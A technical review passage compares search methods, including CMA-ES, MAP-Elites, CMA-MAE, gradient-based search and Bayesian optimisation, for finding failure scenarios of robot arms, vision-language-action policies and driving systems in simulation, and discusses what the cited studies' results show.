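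The same effect appeared in simulated robot tasks, where the search was for good performance instead of failure. In one, an arm with five joints had to reach as deep as possible into a narrow hole without touching the bottom. The depth of the hole varied at random by up to 2 cm. CMA-ES learned quickly at first but then moved to solutions that hit the ground, because a risky reach ranks first whenever the hole happens to be deep. MORE's solutions stayed slightly farther from the bottom. *Robust Black-Box Optimization for Stochastic Search and Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Hüttenrauch and Neumann, 2024) describes another task, in which a robot had to return a table tennis ball to the last 10 cm of the table while the speed of the incoming ball varied. MORE's solutions did so about 90% of the time and CMA-ES's about 60%.

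*Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (Chatzilygeroudis, Rama and colleagues, 2017) used CMA-ES to improve robot controllers inside an uncertain learned model, treating each random rollout as one noisy measurement of the expected reward. The paper argued that CMA-ES doesn't need an accurate expected reward for each candidate, because only the order of the candidates matters. This works if the noise has much the same shape everywhere, because the better candidate then tends to rank higher. The noise isn't the same shape in the example above, where A is erratic and B is steady.

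Averaging four rollouts per scene fixes the problem in the example. An A scene then beats the B scenes only if it scores 10 at least three times, and the A scenes' share of the influence falls from 55% to 19%. Hüttenrauch and Neumann say that averaging several evaluations gives a reliable ranking. Their comparisons don't include a version of CMA-ES that does this, so the gap between 90% and 60% shows how much ignoring the noise hurts performance, but is weaker evidence of how well CMA-ES could do at its best.

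With a plain pass/fail score this bias disappears, because a scene with a higher failure rate always has a better chance of ranking high. It returns when the tester adds graded terms that are occasionally very large, such as impact speed. Even then it may be harmless, because a tester who needs only one failure can use a scene that ends in a severe failure three times out of ten.

MORE starts with a simple linear model and fits the full quadratic only when it has at least 10% more samples than the quadratic has unknowns. For 25 parameters, that means 387 rollouts, most of a budget of 500. On test functions with many peaks, MORE often settled on a local peak. For a search with a small rollout budget and many parameters, it is more practical to use CMA-ES with a larger population, and with repeats where the scores are very uneven.

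### Workers, stopping and restarts

If the tester can run several simulators at once, λk should be a multiple of the number of simulators. With 16 simulators and one rollout per candidate, the default population of 13 leaves three idle. A population of 17 is worse, because 15 simulators wait while one runs the last candidate. Nomura and colleagues raise the same problem with methods that change λ during the search. A fixed λ with an adaptive learning rate keeps all the simulators busy. Even then, each generation has to wait for its slowest rollout. Failed rollouts often last until the time limit, so generations may take longer as the search finds more failures.

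When to stop depends on the goal. A tester who only wants to know whether a failure exists can stop at the first one that recurs when rerun, but finding the worst condition means continuing until the candidates are practically identical, for example when all the bowl positions in a generation lie within a millimetre of each other. Stopping while σ is still growing or the average score is still rising wastes the information gathered so far. If the candidates have been nearly identical for twenty generations, the search has gone on too long and the rest of the budget should go to a restart.

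A restart repeats the search from a new random point, with the original σ and the same or a larger λ. In 2005, Anne Auger and Hansen proposed doubling the population at every restart, so that later searches follow the overall slope more closely and are less affected by local bumps. The number of rollouts grows quickly. If each search lasts 38 generations, populations of 13, 26 and 52 need about 3,500 rollouts in total. Hansen later alternated between large and small populations, so that part of the budget goes to searches that need fewer rollouts.

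On a small budget, it is better to restart with the same population size. If one search has a 30% chance of reaching a failure, four independent searches have a 76% chance, whereas a single search that runs four times as long may stay stuck. If several searches end in the same scene, that scene is more likely to be the worst that CMA-ES can reach. The loss has many peaks if every search ends in a different scene. Restarts matter most when finding one peak doesn't help locate higher ones. Nomura and colleagues say that their learning-rate method cannot solve such problems alone and may do worse on them than ordinary CMA-ES.

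### A complete run: Eva-VLA

*Eva-VLA* (Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) searches for failures of VLAs by running CMA-ES separately over three kinds of change to a LIBERO scene: an object's orientation (three rotation angles), the lighting (four parameters), and the position of a patch on the work surface (two coordinates). The bounds keep the patch well inside the camera's view. The score measures how far the policy's actions deviate from its actions in the normal scene and adds a large bonus if the task fails.

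CMA-ES's default populations for two, three and four parameters are 6, 7 and 8, so the search's 10 candidates per iteration are slightly generous. Its 50 iterations are plenty for so few parameters. With three parameters and 10 candidates, CMA-ES replaces about a fifth of its covariance matrix in each iteration. In the first version of the paper, the failure rates rose steeply for about 20 iterations and levelled off between iterations 40 and 50. Two searches of 25 iterations would have taken as many evaluations as one of 50 and would have shown whether independent starts find the same weakness.

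For π0.5, the average failure rates were:

| What the search changed | Parameters | Normal scene | Random values | Optimised values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object orientation | 3 | 4% | 35% | 86% |
| Lighting | 4 | 4% | 5% | 12% |
| Patch position | 2 | 4% | 12% | 46% |

As in the spotlight search, deviation is a sensible guide when only the light changes. It suits rotations less well, because a turned object needs a different grasp. This hardly matters, because at a failure rate of 35% the first ten candidates almost certainly include a failure, and the bonus then guides the search. For lighting, the bonus is the weak point, because the policy fails almost as often under normal light as under random light, so most early failures probably have nothing to do with the light. If each candidate runs only once, a large bonus pulls the search towards lights under which the policy failed by chance.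 The final 12% may mean that π0.5 is robust to changes in light, or that the search followed noise.

OpenVLA-OFT was more sensitive to light. In the 2025 version of the paper, its average failure rate was 5% in normal scenes, 26% under random light and 48% under optimised light. The search on OpenVLA-OFT had many more real failures to learn from.

### Optimisation or selection?

The random baseline of 35% is an average, while the optimised figure of 86% is the worst result found in a search of 500 candidates. The increase therefore comes both from CMA-ES steering towards bad orientations and from picking the worst of many candidates.

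The second effect could be large. Suppose the policy's failure rate is spread evenly between 0 and 70% across orientations. The average is then 35%, as in the table, but the worst of 500 random orientations has a failure rate of almost 70%. Picking it would account for about 35 of the 51 points, without any steering. If instead every orientation had a failure rate of 35%, picking the worst would gain nothing. We can't distinguish these cases from the averages alone. The curve that rises quickly and then levels off doesn't help either, because the worst result so far in a series of random draws follows the same pattern.

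To separate them, a random search with the same 500 rollouts could run 400 random orientations once each, pick the 20 with the highest scores and run each of those five more times. The tester would then measure the failure rates of the random winner and the CMA-ES winner in new rollouts, and repeat the comparison with several random seeds. The patch doesn't need even random sampling, because it has only two coordinates and 484 rollouts cover a grid of 22 by 22 positions. The grid would also show the shape of the whole dangerous region. The same budget allows about eight values for each of the three rotation angles, but fewer than five for each of the four light parameters. CMA-ES therefore has the least room to beat simple methods on the patch. Its advantage should grow with the number of parameters, provided that differences in score can guide the search towards failures.

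### Could any policy have done the task?

With three free rotation angles, an object can end up on its side or upside down. This makes some tasks harder and others impossible. For example, a robot can still carry a bottle that is lying down, but it can't put anything into an upside-down bowl without first turning it over. An object that starts balanced on an edge may also fall over before the arm reaches it, so the policy is tested on a different scene from the one the search chose.

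π0.5 succeeded in 65% of rollouts with random orientations, so many of them clearly leave the task possible. This says little about the orientations that the search found. If only 1% of orientations make the task impossible, 500 random draws will include about five of them, and all five will get the failure bonus every time. A search for the highest failure rate is likely to end up in just such a place.

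Liu and colleagues also trained the policy on the scenes that the search had found, which lowered its failure rate under optimised rotations from 85.8% to 56.8%. This improvement shows that at least some of the failures in such scenes come from the policy. More training might fix the remaining failures, or some of the tasks might be impossible for any policy. Running a reference controller in the same orientations could help distinguish these cases. The search could also be limited to turning objects about the vertical axis. This leaves one angle instead of three and keeps every object upright, but the search would then miss any real weakness in handling objects that have fallen over.

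## Finding many different failures instead of one

CMA-ES draws its next test conditions from a single normal distribution, which has only one peak. Suppose one test parameter runs from 0 to 1 and the policy fails equally badly near 0.2 and near 0.8. The search starts at 0.5 with σ = 0.3 and eight candidates per generation. If, by chance, the candidates ranked first, second and fourth lie near 0.8 and the third lies near 0.2, the default weights move the mean to 0.71. Even if σ stays the same, the next candidates are about four times as likely to land near 0.8 as near 0.2, so the imbalance tends to grow. Once σ has shrunk to 0.1 and the mean has reached 0.8, the other failure is six standard deviations away, and only about one draw in a billion reaches that far.

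The search can't cover both failures by keeping its sampling distribution wide, because many rollouts would then fall between them, where the policy succeeds. A larger population makes the search more likely to find the higher of two peaks, but it still converges to only one.

One failure proves that a policy can fail, but engineers need to know about the others to fix it. *LAMBDA* (Wu, Chen et al., 2024) gives the example of an automated car that follows another vehicle while a third approaches from behind in the next lane. If the vehicle in front brakes hard, the automated car may run into it, or swerve and collide with the one in the next lane. A search that finds only the first kind of crash might lead engineers to make the car swerve earlier, which could cause more of the second. Wu and colleagues simulated 10,000 combinations of two parameters in this situation and found three main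 dangerous regions. The simulations took 33 hours, and a grid that fine would be impractical with 25 parameters.

### What restarts can do

The simplest way to find more failures is to run CMA-ES again from another random point. The trouble is that searches which know nothing of each other often end in the same place. If q failures are equally likely to attract a search, finding all of them takes on average

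$$q \left( 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{q} \right)$$

searches, which is about 8 for four failures and 29 for ten. Unequal failures are worse. If one of four attracts 70% of the searches and the others 10% each, the average rises from 8 to 18.

In *Avoiding Redundant Restarts in Multimodal Global Optimization*, de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues (2024) describe a run on a function with four optima. Eight of the twelve searches ended at local optima that earlier searches had already found. Across their benchmarks, this happened most on functions with many peaks and no overall slope towards the best one. When the population doubled at each restart, the repeated searches took more function evaluations.

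Their remedy is to reject candidates that come too close to where earlier searches ended. To check whether two end points belong to the same peak, the program tests up to ten points on the straight line between them. In a failure search, a score that drops below both ends would indicate two separate peaks. This test is less reliable when rollouts are noisy, because one lucky success on the line can make a single failure look like two. A poor choice of size for the forbidden regions also made the search worse on some functions. *The Modular CMA-ES* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that now includes this option.

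Even perfect restarts would find only local maxima of the failure rate. If the failure rate rises steadily as the lamp gets lower, every search ends with the lamp at table height, and the tester never learns that the arm already fails 60% of the time with the lamp half a metre above the table.

### Keeping the worst scene of each kind

A quality-diversity search looks for a collection of high-scoring scenes that differ in chosen ways. The tester picks a few measures, numbers that describe a scene or what happened in it, such as the lamp's height or the time of a collision. Dividing the range of each measure into intervals gives a grid called the archive. Each cell stores the highest-scoring scene found so far whose measures fall within its intervals, called the cell's elite.

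MAP-Elites, the best-known method of this kind, comes from Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). In a failure search it works like this:

1. Draw some scenes at random, run the policy in each, and put each scene in the cell that matches its measures.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its scene and add a little random noise to the test parameters.
3. Run the policy in the new scene, and compute its failure loss L and its measures.
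4. Store the new scene if its cell is empty or holds a scene with a lower L, then go back to step 2.

A scene competes only with others in its own cell, so a mild failure can stay in the archive until the search finds a worse one for that cell. A changed copy of the mild failure may then lead to a severe failure that a search from the normal scene would have missed.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used MAP-Elites to test a robot arm that shares control with a person. The user steers the arm towards a bottle with a joystick. The robot uses the joystick movements to guess which bottle the user wants, and helps move the arm there. The search varied the position of each bottle and five sideways errors in a simulated user's path, which makes nine parameters for two bottles. The loss was the time the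 arm took to reach the right bottle, with a limit of 10 seconds.

One axis of the archive was the distance between the bottles. The other was either the size of the user's errors or an estimate of how rational the user's movements looked. Each method tried 10,000 scenarios per trial. The table shows the share of cells each method filled, averaged over five trials.

| Second axis of the archive | Bottles | Random search | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
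|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's rationality | 2 | 22% | 25% | 63% |
| Size of user's errors | 2 | 48% | 39% | 63% |
| Size of user's errors | 3 | 42% | 35% | 57% |

CMA-ES filled fewer cells than random search in two of the three cases, even though it used restarts with growing populations. But most of the scenarios from random search fall in the middle of the distance axis, because bottles placed uniformly on a table are seldom very close together or very far apart.

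MAP-Elites is designed to increase coverage, which also counts cells in which the robot did well. CMA-ES found fewer kinds of scenario, but they were somewhat worse for the robot on average. Dividing the study's total scores by the number of filled cells gives average times of 7.3, 7.6 and 8.4 seconds for CMA-ES, compared with 6.4, 7.1 and 7.8 seconds for MAP-Elites.

Some of the failures were predictable, since a user who steers badly can lead the robot to the wrong bottle. But the archive also contained timeouts for users who steered almost perfectly. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed one, they saw two bottles, one close behind the other. The user wanted the far one, but the robot stopped at the near one and stayed there.

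They traced this to two causes. The robot's cost function dropped as the gripper came near any bottle, which made the robot assign too high a probability to that bottle being the goal. The simulated user also pushed the joystick more gently near each point on the planned path, so the robot's motion cancelled the user's command. Removing the drop in the cost function fixed the problem. A real user could also have escaped by pushing harder, but would have had to work against the robot's motion.

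Every timeout scores 10 seconds, whether the user steers well or badly, so a search for the longest time would not rank this failure above other timeouts. The failure stood out because the archive has separate cells for users who steer well.

### Letting CMA-ES fill the archive

MAP-Elites adds noise of a fixed size and shape, so it never learns which parameters should change together. Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*, combined it with CMA-ES. In their method, CMA-ME, several CMA-ES searches share one archive. The searches can rank their candidates in different ways, and the most useful version ranks them by how much they improve the archive:

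- A scene that lands in an empty cell ranks above every scene that lands in an occupied one. Among such scenes, the higher L wins.
- A scene that lands in an occupied cell scores its own L minus the L of the scene stored there.
- If no scene in a generation improves the archive, the search restarts from a randomly chosen archived scene.

The usual CMA-ES rules still update the mean, step size and covariance matrix, but they use improvement instead of L. Once a cell holds a bad scene, a similar scene adds almost no improvement, so the search moves elsewhere.

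On a test function with 20 parameters, CMA-ES filled 14% of the archive, MAP-Elites 40% and CMA-ME 60%. With 100 parameters, the figures fell to 7%, 16% and 21%. CMA-ES came closest to the function's best value in both cases, so it remains the better choice for finding only the worst condition.

CMA-ME can leave a bad region too soon. If a scene with a loss of 99 replaces one with a loss of 0.3, it earns 98.7. A neighbour with a loss of 100 then earns only 1, although it is worse for the policy. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, slow this down. Their method, CMA-MAE, gives each cell a threshold t, and a scene scores L − t. Whenever L exceeds t, the threshold rises part of the way towards it:

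$$t \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\, t + \alpha L$$

Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1, the threshold starts at 0, and the search keeps finding scenes in the same cell in which the policy fails 75% of the time:

| Scene | Threshold before | Score, 0.75 − t | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.675 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.608 | 0.203 |
| 4 | 0.203 | 0.547 | 0.258 |
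| 5 | 0.258 | 0.492 | 0.307 |

A scene in an untouched cell where the policy fails half the time scores 0.5. It ranks below the first four scenes in the table but above the fifth, so the search can explore the bad region for several generations before scenes in other regions rank higher. With α = 1, the second scene would already score zero, much as in CMA-ME. With α = 0, the threshold never rises, and the search ranks scenes as plain CMA-ES does.

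The thresholds also help when every scene gets the same L, because the least-visited cells then have the lowest thresholds and give the highest scores. This makes the search spread out instead of drifting.

On a test function with a 100 × 100 archive, CMA-MAE filled 83% of the cells, MAP-Elites 51% and CMA-ME 43%. CMA-MAE's coverage stayed between 76% and 83% for learning rates α from 0.001 to 0.1, but fell to 44% at α = 1 and 6% at α = 0. These searches ran for 10,000 generations, far too many to be practical when each rollout takes a minute. The right α also depends on the size of the cells. If each cell is split into four, scenes reach any one cell a quarter as often, so an α of 0.01 has to increase to about 0.04.

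In *CaDRE*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2024) applied a version of CMA-ME to driving. In three recorded traffic situations, they changed the steering and acceleration of one nearby car to make it hit the car under test. The archive's three axes were the size of the steering change, the time of the collision and its direction. With the same number of samples, their method filled 54 to 57% of the cells, compared with 16 to 23% for CMA-ES. Its archived scenes also had a higher average score, so the added variety did not make them less severe.

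Their restarts favour archived scenes with many empty cells around them. In one of the traffic situations, they tried two strengths of this preference with five different cars. The change in total score ranged from −11% to +33%, with the largest gain for the car that had scored lowest without the preference. The car under test followed a simple rule, braking and swerving when another vehicle came within five metres ahead, so the crashes are weak evidence of how a real driving system would behave.

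### Q-DEG: an archive of failures for vision-language-action models

Zhao and colleagues used the CMA-ES scenes from LIBERO in the first section as a baseline. Their method, Q-DEG, uses CMA-MAE with the same 25 parameters, repair step and four rollouts per scene. Each generation has eight scenes, and Q-DEG lowers a repaired scene's score by a penalty for the size of the repair.

The loss is the share of a scene's four rollouts that fail, except that it is zero if all four fail. Such a scene may be impossible, and it provides no successful rollout for retraining. A usable scene therefore has one, two or three failures. Some scenes qualify by chance, since normal scenes would have at least one failure in four rollouts 6 to 14% of the time, depending on the policy.

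Q-DEG takes its measures from the policy's embedding instead of having the tester choose them. The embedding is a list of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers that the network computes just before it produces its first action. If two scenes give similar embeddings, the policy presumably treats them as similar. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the two directions in which the embeddings vary most, and these become the axes of a 100 × 100 archive. Q-DEG needs access to the network's internals to read the embeddings, so it can't test the policy as a black box.

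With 3,200 rollouts, plain CMA-ES found about as many usable scenes as Q-DEG for π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, but its scenes clustered around a few configurations. For π0.5, Q-DEG found more usable scenes. To compare variety, Zhao and colleagues gave the first image of each scene to a separate vision network and measured how far apart the network's outputs were. Q-DEG's scenes were more varied by this measure for all three policies. Q-DEG wasn't optimising this measure, so it is a fairer test than archive coverage.

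Uniform sampling over the full parameter ranges found 179 usable scenes for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT, and none for π0-FAST, because π0-FAST failed too consistently.

Whether Q-DEG or CMA-ES produced harder scenes depended on the policy. In new rollouts, π0-FAST succeeded 55% of the time in Q-DEG's scenes and 28% in CMA-ES's. π0.5 did worse in Q-DEG's scenes, at 38% against 55%, and OpenVLA-OFT did about equally well in both, at 47% and 46%.

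Zhao and colleagues don't state whether the 3,200 rollouts were for each of the ten tasks or for all of them together. A shared budget is more likely, because they set up the archives with 32 scenes per task and 320 per trial, so each trial covered all ten tasks. Each task would then have had 80 scenes, or ten generations. Under the default formulas, CMA-ES replaces only about 5% of its starting covariance matrix in ten generations, compared with about 43% in the 100 generations that a separate budget for each task would allow.

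Under either reading, the archive stayed nearly empty, because even 800 scenes can fill at most 8% of 10,000 cells. A scene in a new cell has a threshold of zero, so its score is just its failure rate, as in CMA-ES. The thresholds affect scores only when multiple scenes fall in the same cell. The rest of Q-DEG's variety probably comes from its restarts, which begin at the worst scene of a randomly chosen occupied cell. The study does not report whether the CMA-ES baseline restarted. Both searches also began with a narrow distribution around the normal scene, which makes plain CMA-ES more likely to get stuck nearby. A CMA-ES baseline with wide restarts would show how much the archive itself contributes.

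### Does variety help retraining?

Zhao and colleagues then retrained each policy on its own successful rollouts, one from each usable scene, mixed with some of the original training data. They did this separately for the scenes from Q-DEG, CMA-ES and random sampling near the normal scene. The table gives success rates averaged over four test sets: the normal scenes and a set of held-out scenes from each of the three methods.

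| Policy | Not retrained | Random scenes | CMA-ES scenes | Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52% | 49% | 46% | 56% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61% | 70% | 65% | 79% |
| π0.5 | 67% | 69% | 79% | 81% |

Q-DEG has the highest average in every row. It leads CMA-ES by more than 10 points for π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, but by only 2 points for π0.5, even though it had more scenes to train on there. The table has no error bars, so the 2-point lead could be chance. The larger leads are also better evidence that variety helps, because Q-DEG and CMA-ES had found similar numbers of scenes for those two policies.

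One of the four test sets comes from Q-DEG and one from CMA-ES, which could favour the policies trained on similar scenes. On the other two sets, Q-DEG's lead over CMA-ES is 9, 8 and 3 points, so its advantage isn't limited to its own scenes. On the CMA-ES test set, however, π0.5 did better after training on CMA-ES scenes (69%) than after training on Q-DEG scenes (58%).

Training on clustered failures can make a policy worse. After π0-FAST trained on the CMA-ES scenes, its success rate fell from 28 to 25% on held-out scenes from the same search and from 97 to 83% in normal scenes. Q-DEG training also lowered success in normal scenes, but by less, from 97 to 90% for π0-FAST and by 2 to 3 points for the other two policies.

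Much of π0.5's improvement was possible without search. Its average on the same four test sets was 67% before retraining, 76% after training on the 179 scenes from uniform sampling, and 81% with Q-DEG. A tester with a strong policy could try uniform sampling first. It didn't help π0-FAST, which had no usable scenes to train on.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a version of π0.5 in simulation for a real arm. They then retrained it separately on the scenes from each method and tested each version on two tasks, with 20 attempts per task. The version retrained on Q-DEG scenes moved the gripper to the correct bowl more consistently than the others, which often went to the same wrong spot. An attempt counted as a success if the gripper closed in around the bowl's rim, even if the arm didn't lift the bowl.

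### Choosing the measures

The measures determine which differences the archive preserves. In the shared-autonomy study, the archive had an axis for the distance between the bottles but none for their alignment. Two bottles 8 cm apart can stand side by side or one behind the other. If the user's errors are also similar, both scenes fall in the same cell, and the archive keeps only the one that takes longer. Fontaine and Nikolaidis noticed the alignment only by replaying the scenes, and they suggest making it an axis in the next search.

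Measures that come from the policy's embedding don't require the tester to guess what matters, but their axes have no names. The tester can't tell from a cell in Q-DEG's archive whether the camera or the bowl caused the failure, and still has to look at the scene. The embeddings also come from the start of the rollout, so if the arm drops the bowl in one scene and knocks over the plate in another, the two failures can share a cell because the scenes looked alike at first. And the two axes capture only about half of the variation in the embeddings, so scenes that differ in the full embedding can end up in the same cell.

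The archive quickly becomes too large as axes are added. With 20 intervals per axis, two axes give 400 cells, three give 8,000 and four give 160,000. A few hundred rollouts are enough for two axes with perhaps five to ten intervals each. The tester can also log every scene and sort the log afterwards by other measures without running more rollouts, but the search won't have sought variety along those measures.

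Noise inflates the score that a cell keeps, just as it inflates the best score in a generation, and the effect grows with every scene tried in that cell. If the policy's true failure rate is 30%, the chance that at least one scene in the cell has shown exactly three failures in four rollouts rises from 8% after one scene to 54% after ten. A map of failure rates therefore looks worse in the cells that the search has visited most, even if the policy is equally reliable everywhere. Rerunning each archived scene before colouring in the map removes this bias.

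Failures can also differ in the wording of the instruction. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, leave the scene unchanged and search for different wordings that still describe the task correctly but make the policy fail. An archive of lamp and bowl positions would contain none of these failures.

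## When another search method does better

CMA-ES needs parameters that vary continuously, a score that ranks the runs, and enough runs for at least a few dozen generations. It does not use the size of the differences between scores, the order of events within a run, or the tester's knowledge of how robots and cars move. Most other search methods use some of this information and do better when it is available and relevant to the failure.

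### A comparison on simulated traffic

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) compared CMA-ES with several other search methods in the driving simulator CARLA. The tested policy was a neural network that takes a view of the road and the other vehicles from above as input. On 80 routes, with one, two or four other cars, each search tried to make one of those cars collide with the tested car within 20 seconds. It could set the steering and acceleration of each of the other cars four times a second, so it had 160 parameters to choose per car, or 640 for four cars. A collision counted only if the other cars stayed on the road and didn't hit each other. Each search had 180 seconds per route on one graphics processor.

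| Search | 1 car, 160 parameters | 2 cars, 320 | 4 cars, 640 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 62.5% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 66.7% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 63.8% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| CMA-ES | 67.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Full gradient | 78.8% | 72.5% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| KING (partial gradient) | 86.3% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 82.5% |

CMA-ES caused collisions in only four more of the 240 cases than random search, and with four cars it did worse. The routes of the other cars already passed close to the tested car, so random changes were often enough. KING's collision rate was 14 points higher than CMA-ES's, a relative increase of about 20%. This advantage came from the harder cases, since the two methods were almost equally fast on the easier half. CMA-ES needed 8.2 seconds on average to reach a 50% collision rate, and KING needed 7.8.

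KING uses only part of the gradient. When another car steers differently, that car's position changes, and so does what the tested car sees and how it reacts. KING differentiates only the change in position, using a bicycle model, which is a few simple formulas for how a vehicle moves when it steers and accelerates. The gradient omits the tested car's reactions, though the car still reacts in every new simulation.

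The full gradient, which also passes through the policy and the renderer, gave worse results because each iteration took 3.3 seconds instead of 1.9, which left time for about 55 iterations instead of 95. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the part through the policy and the renderer will matter more for policies that are harder to make crash.

### Why a rough gradient can be enough

If the loss rises steadily in one direction, the fraction of a search step that goes uphill is the cosine of the angle between the step and that direction. For a step along a rough gradient that points 60 degrees away from that direction, the fraction is 0.5, however many parameters there are.

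For CMA-ES, the cosine falls sharply as the number of parameters grows. With the default settings and a circular cloud, the mean's step in one generation has an average cosine of about 0.43 for 25 parameters and 0.13 for 640. This is because the random parts of the candidates' steps only partly cancel in the average, and there are many more of them in 640 dimensions. With 25 parameters, a CMA-ES step is almost as well aimed as the rough gradient, though it takes 13 runs. With 640 parameters, it takes 23 runs and climbs only a quarter as far as a step of the same length along the rough gradient.

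CMA-ES can't make up for this by learning the shape of the cloud, because the search is too short. With four cars, it had time for about 120 iterations. Even if each iteration was a whole generation, it replaced only about 0.3% of its starting covariance matrix.

### Where the gradient doesn't reach

A partial gradient helps only if the failure depends on the part that the tester can differentiate. KING's formulas describe where cars go, which largely determines whether they collide. The formulas don't include lamps, so the gradient for a lamp would be zero however badly its shadow misled the policy. If the policy fails to recognise a lorry from certain angles, the gradient can help move the lorry closer but can't show which angles cause the failure. It also can't help find failures that depend on physical contact, because the formulas don't describe contact and its outcome can change abruptly.

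Hanselmann and colleagues also tried KING on TransFuser, a policy that drives from camera images and laser scans, even though CARLA renders these without derivatives. In scenes with four other cars, TransFuser collided at least 80% of the time. About a fifth of the scenes were too hard even for a rule-based driver with access to the exact positions of all the cars.

A tester can check where failures arise before choosing a method. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) examined the collisions of DiffusionDrive, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. In 95.9% of them, the network had detected the other vehicle. They therefore searched without rendering images. They copied the part of the network that plans the path and trained a small adapter to feed it the true positions of the road users, which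 let them compute gradients through the planner.

Finding 50 scenes this way took about 30 GPU-hours. Seyam and colleagues estimate that a gradient-free search on the real planner would take 4,300, because each candidate needs a rendered video, which takes 1.4 GPU-hours. Most of the difference comes from skipping the rendering. CMA-ES could also search on the same copy without rendering, and the estimate doesn't show how well it would do. The failures seem to carry over to the real planner, because retraining it on rendered versions of the 50 scenes cut its collision rate from 37.5% to 19.2% in a separate test.

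If the failure comes from perception, the tester needs a differentiable renderer. *ALLUDE* (2026) describes work that uses such renderers to find surface patterns that mislead object detectors.

### Learned world models as simulators

A world model that predicts the next camera image could replace both the physics engine and the renderer, but the search would then depend on how well the world model reproduces the policy's failures. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven world models with RoboTwin, an ordinary simulator of two-armed robots. They chose 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points from one scene to the other, and remeasured the difference with fresh random seeds. The world models understated this difference in 400 of 420 comparisons.

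In one task, turning a bottle another 20 degrees lowered the policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the world models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 points. Chance can't explain these errors, because repeated runs in RoboTwin differed by only 0.5 to 2 points on average.

A failure search relies on these differences between similar scenes. If the world model understates them, the ranking reflects the policy's performance less accurately, and the search may find scenes where the world model is wrong instead of scenes where the policy fails. Screening candidates with a world model before running them in an ordinary simulator is also risky, because it may discard real failures.

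### Few parameters and expensive runs

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the runs so far. For any untried condition θ, the model gives a predicted loss $\hat{L}(\theta)$ and an uncertainty $s(\theta)$. A common rule is to test next the condition with the highest value of

$$\hat{L}(\theta) + \beta\, s(\theta)$$

where β sets how strongly the search favours conditions it knows little about. Every earlier run helps to choose the next one, whereas CMA-ES discards individual scores after each generation. This makes Bayesian optimisation attractive when the tester can afford only 50 or 100 runs.

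Bayesian optimisation did well with few tests in *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which searched for inputs that make a world model's predictions go badly wrong. Each search could test 64 of the 12,016 possible inputs. Random search found an error above a fixed threshold in 10.9% of its attempts, and Bayesian optimisation did so in 40.6%. A version that also tried changing one setting of a good input at a time reached 54.7%, but its lead over plain Bayesian optimisation could be chance (p = 0.061).

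Bayesian optimisation also did best in *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021). *AdvSim* changed how one nearby vehicle moved in recorded city traffic and simulated what the tested car's laser scanner would then have measured. The driving system P3 had to plan the next five seconds from one second of this data.

| Search | Runs per scene | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No search, original traffic | – | 8.5% |
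| Bayesian optimisation | 75 | 28.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 23.3% |
| Natural evolution strategies | 400 | 19.1% |
| One parameter at a time | 100 | 14.7% |
| Bandit-based gradient estimate | 100 | 14.6% |

Bayesian optimisation had the smallest budget, so the unequal budgets can't explain its lead. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the small number of parameters and to a score that doesn't change smoothly, which hurts methods that estimate a gradient. The comparison includes a natural evolution strategy but not CMA-ES. That strategy only estimates a gradient from samples and doesn't adapt the shape of its sampling distribution, so we can't infer much from its result about how CMA-ES would have done.

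In the KING comparison, Bayesian optimisation did slightly worse than random search. With hundreds of parameters, a hundred runs are too far apart to show much about the conditions between them. The method's own calculations also add time. Each iteration took 1.5 seconds with one car and 2.1 with four, compared with 1.3 and 1.5 for random search. The time needed to fit a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs. Basic Bayesian optimisation also picks one condition at a time, so a tester with 16 simulators would leave most of them idle.

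*Improving CMA-ES convergence speed, efficiency, and reliability in noisy robot optimization problems* (2026) describes a version of CMA-ES that spends more time on candidates that are hard to rank because their scores are noisy. In simulated tuning problems, Bayesian optimisation was more efficient than this version and equally reliable when the loss was simple, but less efficient and less reliable when the loss was complex. These searches looked for good robot settings instead of failures, but noise makes candidates hard to rank in both cases.

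### When random sampling is enough

If a few dozen random runs produce several failures, a more elaborate search adds little unless the tester wants the worst failure. The range of scenes searched matters as much as the search method. When Zhao and colleagues sampled scenes close to the normal ones, the two stronger policies rarely failed, so a tester who tried only those scenes might have underestimated how common failures are.

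Random runs are also useful for mapping where a policy fails. *ROBOGATE* (2026) used 20,000 simulated runs of a robot arm to train a model that predicts the risk of failure. With runs spread evenly over the parameters, the model gave a failed run a higher risk than a successful one 75.4% of the time. Moving half of the runs to the boundary between success and failure raised this only to 78.0%. CMA-ES runs would be less suitable for such a map because most of them cluster around one failure.

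### Discrete choices

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of scenarios, mixes the entries of the better ones and changes some entries at random. An entry can be a number or an item from a list, so the algorithm handles categories directly. Driving tests involve many categories. *SPHINX* (2026) lists the road layout, the state of the traffic lights and the types of road user, alongside continuous quantities such as speed and timing.

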